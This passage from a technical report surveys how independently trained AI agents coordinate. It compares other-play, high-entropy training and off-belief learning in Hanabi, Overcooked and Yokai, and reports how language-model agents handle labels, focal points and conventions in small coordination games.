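The learned relabellings did not remove every arbitrary habit. Averaging the finished policies over the 120 colour permutations raised the median from 22.03 to 22.50, which suggests that some colour preferences remained. The agent with the best cross-play score in the group also used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with the known symmetries. This is a convention, since the rules of Hanabi attach no such meaning to a rank hint. The agents may therefore have done well partly because their training led them to the same convention,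 which a partner trained by another method might not know.

The size of the improvement may also depend on how the baseline was trained. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Forkel and colleagues showed that changing how much randomness training encourages can meaningfully affect the cross-play scores of IPPO agents.

### The price in Overcooked

Muglich and colleagues used a different search for *OvercookedV2*, the cooperative cooking game. They looked for relabellings that would make one trained policy work well with another. In the one kitchen they tested, the average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the self-play score fell from 162.3 to 27.8.

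The gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from about 156 points to 12. The paper presents this as more consistent coordination, but most of the change came from agents doing worse with their own partners, where they lost about 134.5 points. They gained only about 9 with strangers. An agent would score higher on average with the original self-play policy if more than about 6% of its partners came from its own team. Even if it met only strangers, 15.8 would be a poor score in a kitchen where trained teams score over 160.

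This shows why a small gap is a poor goal by itself. Two agents that never deliver a meal have no gap at all.

Muglich and colleagues give a more useful standard, which is that a set of relabellings should be varied enough to cover the partners an agent could meet, but the relabelled policies should still be good. Other-play with no relabellings is the same as self-play, but if the set includes every possible rearrangement of policies, most training partners are bad and the agent learns the best response to a random player. The Overcooked relabellings may have been too close to that second extreme, which would explain the fall. But in Hanabi, the learned relabellings lowered the score under other-play only slightly, from 23.59 to 23.34.

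### Would other builders find the same differences?

The Hanabi result may not hold for builders whose agents have less in common than these five did. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that success depends heavily on the policies in the pool. If all the policies in a pool share a habit, a relabelling may preserve their scores but fail on a policy without that habit. The five pools in Hanabi came from the same program with different seeds, so they were probably much more alike than rival firms' pools would be.

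The search also considers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, which is enough in some games. In a two-round game with three levers, where a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, players who pull different levers in the first round can both switch to the remaining lever in the second. They match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second, for an expected score of 4/3. Five agents, each with a pool of 20 policies, all found exactly the six permutations of the levers.

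With two levers, learned symmetries fail in the same way as other-play with a complete list of symmetries, because no relabelling the search considers turns "repeat" into "switch". Adding policies to the pool would not help, even if the pool then contained both habits.

Builders might also write different programs from the same description. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested this for ordinary other-play by varying the network design and training settings in a game called Yokai. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, almost the same as the 4.89 for agents from the same version. This is encouraging, but the study did not test learned symmetries, which leave more room for disagreement because two firms would have to choose how to train the pool, which swaps to try, how many relabellings to keep and how to measure whether an observation has been restored. Muglich and colleagues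 note that the search is also highly sensitive to the network's starting weights, which the firms might not share.

It would therefore be safer for builders to publish the relabellings they find, not just the method for finding them. Others could then test those relabellings on their own policies and reject any that lower the score.

### Symmetries in images and in parts of a task

Sometimes a builder knows which symmetry to expect but can't write down what it does to the agent's inputs. Turning a drawer on a table is a simple rotation, but its effect on a camera image depends on the angle of view, and it also changes the direction in which a robot has to pull. *MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns both changes together from recordings of a robot at work.

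Each recorded step consists of an image, a command, the next image and a reward. One set of networks transforms the images and the command, and learns to produce plausible steps by training against another network that tries to tell them from real ones. Training also encourages the first set to make two rotations in a row match the single combined rotation, and to make a rotation followed by its reverse restore the original. Leaving everything unchanged would satisfy all these conditions, so Liu and colleagues add a penalty for that, much like the bias in the game with the delayed reward.

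Using the learned transformations to average a robot's policy over rotations raised its average success rate across four simulated tasks from 80.5% to 85.1%. The gain is modest, but nobody had to work out by hand how a rotation changes the camera image.

The builder still has to specify that the symmetry is a rotation. If the drawer faces the same way in every recording, a correctly rotated scene will look unlike anything in the data. Liu and colleagues also point out that a transformation labelled 90 degrees inside the system may not rotate the picture by 90 degrees. Two systems whose builders both specified rotations could therefore learn different changes to the images.

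Other symmetries hold only in part of a task. Two rooms in a building may have the same layout even though the building as a whole has no symmetry, so a search for relabellings of the entire task would miss the match. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) describes an agent that looks for such local matches as it explores. It keeps one representative for each set of equivalent states, along with a map from every other state in the set to that representative. It can then apply what it learns in one room to the other. The agent learned faster than standard Q-learning in large environments with many partial symmetries.

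Agents that have to coordinate can also disagree because they discover arbitrary differences while exploring. An agent that has visited both rooms may treat them as the same before its partner has seen the second one. Even agents built from identical code could then ignore different things until they have had similar experience.

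## Training agents to avoid arbitrary choices without a list

Builders who each learn a list of symmetries can end up with different lists. Two other methods don't use a list. High entropy regularisation rewards agents for acting randomly during training, which stops them from forming arbitrary habits. Off-belief learning makes agents interpret a partner's past actions only by the facts those actions reveal.

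### Rewarding randomness

Entropy measures how random a choice is. It equals minus the sum of p ln p over the available actions, where p is the probability of each action. With three options, it is 0 for a player who always picks the same one and ln 3, or about 1.10, for a player who picks all three equally often. Many training methods add a small entropy bonus to keep agents exploring, with a coefficient α that sets the bonus's weight relative to the reward. Forkel and colleagues use a much larger bonus and then, after training, make each agent always take the most probable action under its policy.

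In a one-move game, two players score 2 if they both pick option 1 or both pick option 2, and −2 if one picks option 1 and the other picks option 2. They score 1 if either picks option 3. Suppose both players pick options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x, y and z. The expected score is then 2x − 2y + z for option 1, 2y − 2x + z for option 2, and 1 for option 3.

Option 1's expected reward exceeds option 2's by 4(x − y), so once the players happen to favour option 1, favouring it more increases their expected reward. The entropy bonus counteracts this. Training settles when each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected reward given how the partner plays. Near a balanced policy, where x and y both equal about p, a slight preference can persist only if α is below 4p. Solving these conditions together gives p ≈ 0.27 and a threshold for α of about 1.10.

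| α | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | 11% | 41% | 1 (in other runs, 2) |
| 1.2 | 28% | 28% | 44% | 3 |

Forkel and colleagues trained five pairs of players at each of six coefficients and found that the switch happens between 1.0 and 1.2. At a coefficient of 1.2, the players average only about 0.69 when they choose actions at random. When they take the most likely action instead, they average 1 with any partner trained the same way.

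### What the theorem covers

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite, fixed-length Dec-POMDP has such a threshold when the policy is a table with one adjustable number for each action after each history. Above the threshold, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that policy respects all the task's symmetries, including any that nobody has noticed.

The proof starts with a bonus so large relative to the reward that the only resting point is to choose every action equally often. As the reward gains weight, this point moves gradually and at first remains the only one. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry always gives a resting point, so if there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

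The theorem covers only exact gradient flow, meaning infinitely small steps along a gradient known without error. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to finite steps with noisy gradient estimates, which is closer to how real training works. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present the extension as a conjecture. Real agents also use neural networks instead of tables, so the evidence for the method in large games comes from experiments.

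The bonus must also apply only to the current choice. Some methods count future entropy as part of the reward, which can encourage arbitrary choices. Suppose players who earn 2 in the three-option game go on to a second round with ten meaningless options. Each player can gain up to ln 10, or about 2.3, of extra entropy in that round. Raising the coefficient then makes settling on option 1 or option 2 more attractive.

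### Results in Hanabi

The table gives average scores for IPPO with a low coefficient of 0.01 and a high one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Self-play, low | Cross-play, low | Self-play, high | Cross-play, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A builder who tunes a two-player agent for self-play would choose the low entropy coefficient. The agent would then score 0.03 points more with its own partner but 9 points less with partners from other runs. This casts doubt on earlier comparisons. For example, IPPO with a high coefficient and no symmetries scores higher in cross-play than the agents that Muglich and colleagues trained with learned symmetries. The two programs differ in other ways, so entropy may not explain the whole difference.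 In Overcooked, earlier studies used coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1, while Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play scores in some kitchens were still improving at 0.5.

Cross-play scores also depend on a setting that controls how heavily training relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward. When Forkel and colleagues increased that reliance slightly by lowering the setting from 0.9 to 0.8, two-player cross-play at a coefficient of 0.05 fell from 24.48 to 16.18, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. Four runs per setting is also very few. A second batch at a coefficient of 0.01, with the same settings as the runs that averaged 15.45, averaged 22.78.

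Builders don't need to use exactly the same coefficient. Agents trained with different coefficients played together almost perfectly if both values were high and close to each other. But networks without memory needed much higher coefficients than networks with memory, and these tests only paired agents that had the same network design.

### When randomness prevents coordination

A good plan may depend on a reliable partner, and a high coefficient makes the partner unreliable during training. In Forkel and colleagues' versions of the cat-and-dog game, Alice should reveal the pet whether doing so lowers the reward by 3 or by 8, because quitting gives a reward of only 1.

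The two codes for the light stop sustaining themselves only when the coefficient reaches about 8. At 8.3, Bob correctly names a visible pet only about 70% of the time, so revealing is worth about 6.6 before subtracting its penalty. With a penalty of 3, Alice still gains more by revealing than by quitting. If the agents take their most likely actions after training, Bob names the pet reliably and the pair earns 7. With a penalty of 8, no coefficient gives the right answer. At 8.3, revealing is worth about −1.4 during training, so Alice learns to quit. She would prefer revealing only at a coefficient below about 4, where the arbitrary codes come back.

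The method can also produce players that respect a symmetry but earn less than they could. Suppose players earn 3 for matching on option 1 or option 2, 2 for matching on option 3, and nothing for a mismatch. Against a nearly random partner, option 3 looks worst. The players end up choosing at random between the first two options and average 1.5, although always picking option 3 would earn 2. The method fails in the lever game for the same reason. Against a random partner, the odd lever is worth 0.09 and each of the others 0.1, so high entropy leads players away from the odd lever. The safe option in the earlier three-option game was much easier to find because it earned 1 whatever the partner did.

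The card game Yokai is a harder case. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a test for AI agents. Players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves a card, and either turns up a hint card or places one. The hints may be misleading. Players can stop early for a much higher score, but they lose if the cards are not yet grouped. Forkel and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play closes only when the coefficient is so high that the agents no longer learn to play effectively.

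Benintendi and colleagues found similar limits in other tasks. In a game where two agents must collect apples together, a high coefficient narrowed the gap without closing it. In an *OvercookedV2* kitchen, the gap closed only after self-play had become much worse. (High entropy also failed in their card-matching game, where no card stands out.)

### Off-belief learning

In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green states a fact, but it may also be a code for something like "play this card". Off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) trains agents to use the fact and ignore the code.

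It does this with two policies. A fixed reference policy π₀, usually random play, explains the past, and the policy in training, π₁, predicts the future. The value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = the sum over all possible situations τ of P(τ | h, π₀) × V(τ, a, π₁)

Here P is the probability of situation τ if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V is the expected reward from taking action a there if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The agent mostly takes the actions with the highest Q.

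In the cat-and-dog game, an Alice who acted at random would turn on the light equally often for either pet, so Bob learns nothing from the light and quits. He can still learn from seeing the pet, and Alice expects him to act sensibly when he does, so she gives up some reward to reveal it. The pair then earns 5 under the original payoffs. Hu and colleagues' agents learned this plan in all ten training runs. An older method, which trains Alice simply to respond to a random partner, doesn't produce this plan, because she then expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet.

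For a given reference policy π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the result is unique. In ordinary training, the policy and the meaning of a signal depend on each other, but here π₀ fixes the meaning in advance. We can therefore work backwards from the last move, where the values depend only on the rewards, and find a single answer for each move.

This argument requires players to move in turn. In a game with one simultaneous move, there are no earlier moves to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Builders can put the moves in an order and hide the first move from the second player, but they have to agree on the order because it can change the result. Ordering the moves also doesn't help in the lever game, because if the second player assumes that the first chose at random, the odd lever again looks slightly worse than the others.

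Hanabi has too many possible situations to list, so training relies on imagined ones:

1. Record games played by π₀ and train a network to predict a player's hidden cards from that player's history.
2. At each turn in training, draw a possible hand from this network in place of the real one.
3. Simulate the agent's action and the partner's reply in this imagined game.
4. Use the resulting rewards, plus the estimated value of the agent's next turn, to update the policy.

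Giving the agent these predictions as an extra input would not be enough, since agents could still develop private codes on top of them.

### What later levels add

A first-level agent makes no inferences from its partner's intentions. To add these inferences, Hu and colleagues train a second level with the first as its reference policy, then a third with the second, and so on. A second-level agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts and choosing sensible actions. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner may know a reason not to make it.

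The table gives scores in two-player Hanabi, including scores with agents trained to imitate human games. Other-play used the same network design.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitators of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
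| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 without conventions. Later levels use conventions, but each level's conventions develop from the level below rather than from accidents of training, so separate runs mostly arrive at the same ones. The scores with models that imitate humans are particularly encouraging because off-belief learning uses no human data.

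Adding levels does not help with every partner. With a partner that mainly hints ranks, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4. In the cat-and-dog game, higher levels began to differ between runs. Some situations are so rare under the level below that small errors determine how they are interpreted, and each new level amplifies those errors.

Off-belief learning also prevents agents from using conventions that form during play. Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game ten times, and the light is on exactly when the pet is a cat. A first-level Bob who sees the pet after every round will still treat the light in round eleven as random, because he assumes a random player produced the first ten signals. This protects him from mistaking a coincidence for a code, but a person would have learned the code by then. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and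 say that overcoming it will require fundamentally new methods.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the two methods with learning an explicit list of expected return symmetries. The figures are for two-player Hanabi, and the off-belief learning figures come from Forkel and colleagues' newer six-level version.

| | High entropy | Off-belief learning | Learned list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder needs | A suitable coefficient, found by trial | A reference policy and a model of hidden information | A pool of trained agents and a search for relabellings |
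| Simulated steps | 10 billion per run | 35 billion, plus imagined moves | 144 billion for the second round of search alone |
| Cross-play score | 24.45 | 24.30 | 21.64 |
| Guarantee | One policy above the threshold, under exact gradient flow | One policy for each reference policy, in turn-based games | None that the list is complete |

High-entropy training takes the least computing time of the three methods, although finding the right coefficient requires several runs at each value. One run took over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with over 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

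The ranking does not carry over to Yokai. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested a small two-player version in which the agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play with colours and rotations | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Five people who played without the memory aid averaged 5.7. Off-belief learning is at a disadvantage here because misleading hints make the hidden colours harder to predict, and because each imagined stretch of play lasts eight steps, compared with two in Hanabi. With three players, the high-entropy agents learned to end the game on their first move.

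Other-play did best, but only when its list of symmetries included both the colours and the rotations of the board. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues listed only the colours, its cross-play score fell to 2.1. It also needed a fairly high entropy coefficient. With both symmetries listed, it scored 1.1 at a coefficient of 0.01, 4.8 at 0.05 and 0 at 0.08, where learning failed. Where possible, builders should therefore list the symmetries they know and then choose the coefficient that gives the best cross-play score.

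The guarantees cover agreement on a policy, but not its quality. In the two-round lever game, other-play left a tie between repeating a successful lever and switching to the other one. Above the entropy threshold, players choose at random in both rounds and average 0, although two players would average ½ if both repeated or both switched. Off-belief learning from random play gives the same result if the builders put the moves in order.

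It is also unclear how well the guarantees hold when builders' programs differ. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* found that other-play's guarantees held in one game, but leaves the question open for off-belief learning. Builders using off-belief learning would need to agree on the reference policy and the number of levels, and their separately trained models of hidden information would have to make similar predictions.

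## Deciding whether names and wording should count

Other-play, high-entropy training and off-belief learning all steer agents away from relying on labels, but people often use labels to coordinate. When two players win a prize if both call heads or both call tails, most people call heads. Two agents that treat the sides of the coin as interchangeable can only guess, so they match half the time.

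The issue is unavoidable for language models because they receive the whole task as text, and every option in it has a name. An agent that learns by trial and error may never see the word "heads".

### The case for using labels

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the coin game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Economists call an option like heads a focal point. Players choose it because they expect their partners to find it prominent too, even though it brings no greater reward than the other options. Schelling thought that people who need to match look for a rule that singles out one option and that a stranger is likely to think of as well, instead of just naming their favourites. For example, a person asked for any number may say 7, but 1 is a better choice when trying to match a stranger, because it comes first.

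*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who simply picked an answer with people who tried to match a partner, and found this kind of shift towards 1. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 301 people in the United States and twelve questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Pairs agreed 14% of the time when they only had to give a valid answer, and 31% of the time when matching could earn them a bonus. Choosing at random from all the world's cities would almost never produce a match.

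Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory explains why an option can stand out to one player and not to another. A player's frame is the set of features they think about, and it determines which options they have. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) describes players who choose rationally, but in a game that depends on what they happen to notice.

Suppose two people have to choose the same door out of ten. Four doors are red and six are blue, and one of the blue doors has a scratched handle. If neither person notices any of this, they can only pick at random, and they match 1 time in 10. If both notice only the colours, each can pick a random red door or a random blue door. Red is better, because two people who both pick red match 1 time in 4, compared with 1 in 6 for blue. Neither can deliberately choose a particular red door, because nothing they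 have noticed distinguishes it from the other three.

Someone who also notices the scratch has to consider whether their partner has seen it. If everyone who notices it picks the scratched door, that person matches their partner with probability v, the chance that the partner noticed it too. If they all ignore it and pick a red door, the probability of a match is 1/4. The scratched door is therefore the better choice if v is above 1/4.

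Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment confirmed most of the theory's claims. Bacharach and Stahl (1997) later combined the theory with a model in which players reason about each other for only a limited number of steps.

### The case for ignoring them

A builder rarely knows v for someone else's system. A robot's camera may be too coarse to show the scratch. One program may list the options alphabetically and another by price, and two agents may read the same website in different languages.

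Even if both systems receive every label, they may find different ones prominent. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that a unique focal point need not exist when players differ in this way. If one player finds the first of two options far more prominent and the other finds the second more prominent, they fail to coordinate every time, whereas tossing coins would have worked half the time.

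*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) treats the information in a frame as a set of symmetries consistent with the payoffs. In other-play, a builder who lists all ten doors as interchangeable assumes that nobody will use the colours or the scratch. If the builder instead lists red doors as interchangeable only with other red doors, and unscratched blue doors only with other unscratched blue doors, the assumption is that everybody can use both the colours and the scratch.

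How sure a builder needs to be that partners read a label the same way depends on the agents' other options. In the coin game, they could otherwise only guess, so using the label is worthwhile if the partner reads it the same way more than half the time. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can instead remove the barrier for a safe total of 5. If Bob shares her code with probability q, using the light is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) on average, which is more than 5 only if q is above 75%. Using labels is therefore sensible when the agents have no better option, but using them in place of a safe option requires evidence that partners agree on their meaning.

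### Whether language models share focal points

Ballestero and colleagues also asked 16 language models the twelve questions, 50 times for each question and instruction. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Players | Give any valid answer | Match the partner | Differ from the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
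| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Much of the agreement between models comes from repetitive habits, but some of it is strategic. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers when they could name any number and 78.8% when they had to match. When they had to match on the letter question, they answered "e", the most common letter in English text, half the time.

Thinking about the partner can also reduce agreement. Two copies of one Claude model agreed 89% of the time when they just answered, but only 79% when they tried to match. Different models matched 53% of the time, which is impressive for questions with so many possible answers, but they still failed almost half the time. The cat-and-dog game is a different task, but a code would not be worth using there if two models shared it that rarely.

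Aharon and colleagues used 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had already given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They shuffled the answers so that a model could not succeed by favouring a position. The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. People drew on cultural associations, whereas models relied more on the order of the options or on which option was in some sense central.

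More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking models to choose what people would find most salient also had little effect. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' performance to the human level or above, which suggests that they had learned the associations but didn't use them unprompted.

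### Nine games for language-model agents

Hayler and colleagues tested cases where failing to coordinate has consequences beyond a missed match. They used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game, its role and what has happened so far, then chooses an action. A code agent reads the description and writes a program for both players before the game starts. The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently built partners and should aim for a high score with them.

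Five models wrote programs: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives their average scores when both players came from one program, from two programs by the same model, and from programs by different models.

| Game | Task | One program | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Signal which animal is there | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
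| Ad-hoc conventions | Signal the correct lever in ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Permuted signals | The same, with a hidden link between buttons and signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card; one code is best | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card; two codes are equally good | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle bridge | Cross without both staying on the bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
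| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix game | Find a matching cell in an 11 × 11 table | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted levers | Pick the same of five levers in ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The first two games show the danger of self-play most clearly. Programs from different models averaged −0.51 in the cat-and-dog game, far below the 5 they could have earned by playing safe. They averaged 25.5 in the ten-round version, where revealing the answer every round would have earned 50. A bridge collapse carries a penalty of 1,000, and some programs caused collapses even when they controlled both players.

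Text agents also had trouble, even when playing with copies of themselves. In the cat-and-dog game, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0 or less in 53% of episodes and GPT-5.2 in 9%. Hayler and colleagues found that both models failed often in seven of the nine games.

### More than one "natural" code

The agents usually took their codes from the wording of the game and treated those codes as obvious. In the episode where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose opposite codes, Gemini paired the light being on with the cat, the first animal in the description. It noted that removing the barrier was very safe, but tried for the 10 anyway. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning, so it guessed the dog and never considered quitting.

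Many code agents sorted the words, but they did not all arrive at the same pairing. Some put "on" first and paired it with "cat", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Strict alphabetical order also puts "off" first. An agent that reads the game in German gets another order, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Similarly, the ten-round game lists its signals as square and circle and its levers as blue and red. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the lists, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. Both models' programs earned a perfect 100 with programs by the same model, but Grok's averaged 9.6 and Gemini's averaged −5.9 with programs by other models.

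In the tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 decided that the agent heading right should wait, and GPT-5.2 decided it should go first. If Claude's agent is heading right, both agents wait. If GPT's agent is heading right, both try to enter the gap and neither can move.

Some of the clashing conventions came from human players. Hayler and colleagues tested text agents on a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a red 1 that its partner, GPT-5.2, had just drawn. The hint also covered an older yellow 1 that was no longer useful. Experienced Hanabi players try to hint only cards that will be worth playing. GPT-5.2 interpreted the hint by that convention, played the older card first and lost the game.

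### The same payoffs in different words

Hayler and colleagues also changed the description of the cat-and-dog game without changing its payoffs, and asked each text agent for its move 100 times in the same situation. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also quit more often as Alice, and translating the game into German strengthened that tendency.

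Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. This information should help if the model has a consistent idea of which code is natural, and Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself by always using "on" for cat. But GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75% of the time to about 5%. It turned on the light instead, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light. When they saw a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the barrier over 95% of the time to about half the time.

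Ballestero and colleagues found that the same information had little effect on average in their naming tasks. The difference makes sense because those tasks have no safe option that an overconfident model could pass up.

Labels can also affect a model's choices when it isn't trying to use them as a signal. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the payoffs changed. When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed them erratically. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a preference for the action called A, even when B came first. Including the model's belief about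 its opponent in the prompt greatly reduced this preference.

Researchers therefore often randomise labels. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), each trial uses one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and the options appear in a random order each round. Builders can use the same procedure to test whether names affect an agent's choices. If they do, the builder can ask whether a partner would respond to the names in the same way.

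### Where wording helps

In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C. The second player sees this choice and then makes their own. If both choose B, they earn 8 whatever the cards are. To earn 10, the first player has to use A for one card and C for the other, and the second player has to know which letter stands for which card.

A shared code earns 10, a mismatch can earn 0, and the safe choice earns 8, so using a code is worthwhile only if it works more than 80% of the time. Without labels, the two codes are equally good and the safe choice is sensible. With labels, almost all the code agents settled on A for 1 and C for 2. This code worked more than 80% of the time, and programs from different models averaged 9.53. The letters and numbers each have one familiar order, unlike "on" and "off".

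The hint-and-guess game rewards players for using the meaning of a card's label in several ways. Each player holds five cards, each with a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. If the target is 1B and the hinter also has a 1B, they should show it. Otherwise, a card that shares the number or letter may work. Sometimes the best clue shares nothing with the target. Suppose the target is 2B, the guesser has to choose between 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. Showing 1A would point to the guesser's 1A, so showing 3C suggests 2B.

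Text agents from four developers won every game in which a match, a shared feature or this kind of exclusion was enough, and 92% of those that required both a shared feature and exclusion. Each of the four models gave hints in only 12 games of each kind, but their reasoning resembled that of human players.

They still occasionally failed in ways that people probably wouldn't. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 1C to indicate a 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast sorted both hands and, because the 1C was second among the hinter's cards, guessed the second card in its own hand, a 2A. Code agents routinely relied on such sorting schemes and did poorly. So allowing labels to count doesn't ensure that an agent will use their meaning.

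### Where wording competes with payoffs

The original Tiny Hanabi has a single best code, A for card 2 and C for card 1. An agent that considers only the payoffs has no reason to use another. But this code reverses the familiar order, and some programs used a more natural-looking one. Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2, and calculated that this would earn 9 on average. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned by always choosing B.

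Hayler and colleagues isolated this conflict in a game where two players have to choose the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and another has a big red arrow next to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the best-paying option in both this game and a related one with signals. The other models switched between the two approaches.

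The extra payoff does little to help the players choose. If the lever with the arrow pays 1, the other lever is better only if the partner chooses it more than about 49.8% of the time. The better choice therefore depends almost entirely on which cue the partner puts first. People also have difficulty when labels and payoffs favor different choices. In 2008, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that labels helped players coordinate much less when the players' payoffs differed even slightly.

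Putting payoffs before labels seems the better default, because builders working on the same task are more likely to share its rewards than its wording. A short instruction given to all the models was enough to make them choose the 1.01 lever. But putting payoffs first works only if both systems know the payoffs accurately enough to tell 1.01 from 1.

### When partners have to differ

Names help players choose the same option. They help much less when players need to choose different options, because both may be drawn to the same name. Ballestero and colleagues show that a player who chooses at random among n options will match the other player 1/n of the time and differ (n − 1)/n of the time, whatever the other player does. With five options, random choice succeeds 20% of the time when players need to match and 80% of the time when they need to differ.

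Language models do badly at this partly because they don't randomise well. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies gave the same answer 12% of the time, down from 27%. Making all their output more random also tends to reduce agreement, but it does so in matching tasks too.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found the same asymmetry in 13 models that knew they were playing with copies of themselves. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium without coordination. Most models scored above 0 when both copies had to choose the same action, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose different actions, because both tended to reason their way to the same one.

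In such games, labels have to distinguish the players instead of the options. "The agent heading right goes first" would work in the tunnel if everybody used it. Both agents can see which way they are heading, so they already share the label and only need to agree on what it means.

### More capable models

Greater capability does not reliably solve these problems. In the cat-and-dog game, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually chose the safe option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often assumed that its partner would share a convention with it.

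The newest models in the study gave mixed results. The table shows how often they removed the barrier as Alice at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning helped all three, Claude Opus 5 the most. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code for the light, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 as Alice, the score for removing the barrier, in all 20 of its games (five with each of four partners).

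Sinishaw and colleagues likewise found that larger open-weight models didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, although the two commercial models they tested did much better than the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. Builders therefore can't infer from a model's general ability how it will treat names and wording. They have to test it with the version, reasoning effort and wording they plan to use, and test again when any of these changes.

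## Settling on an option during the interaction

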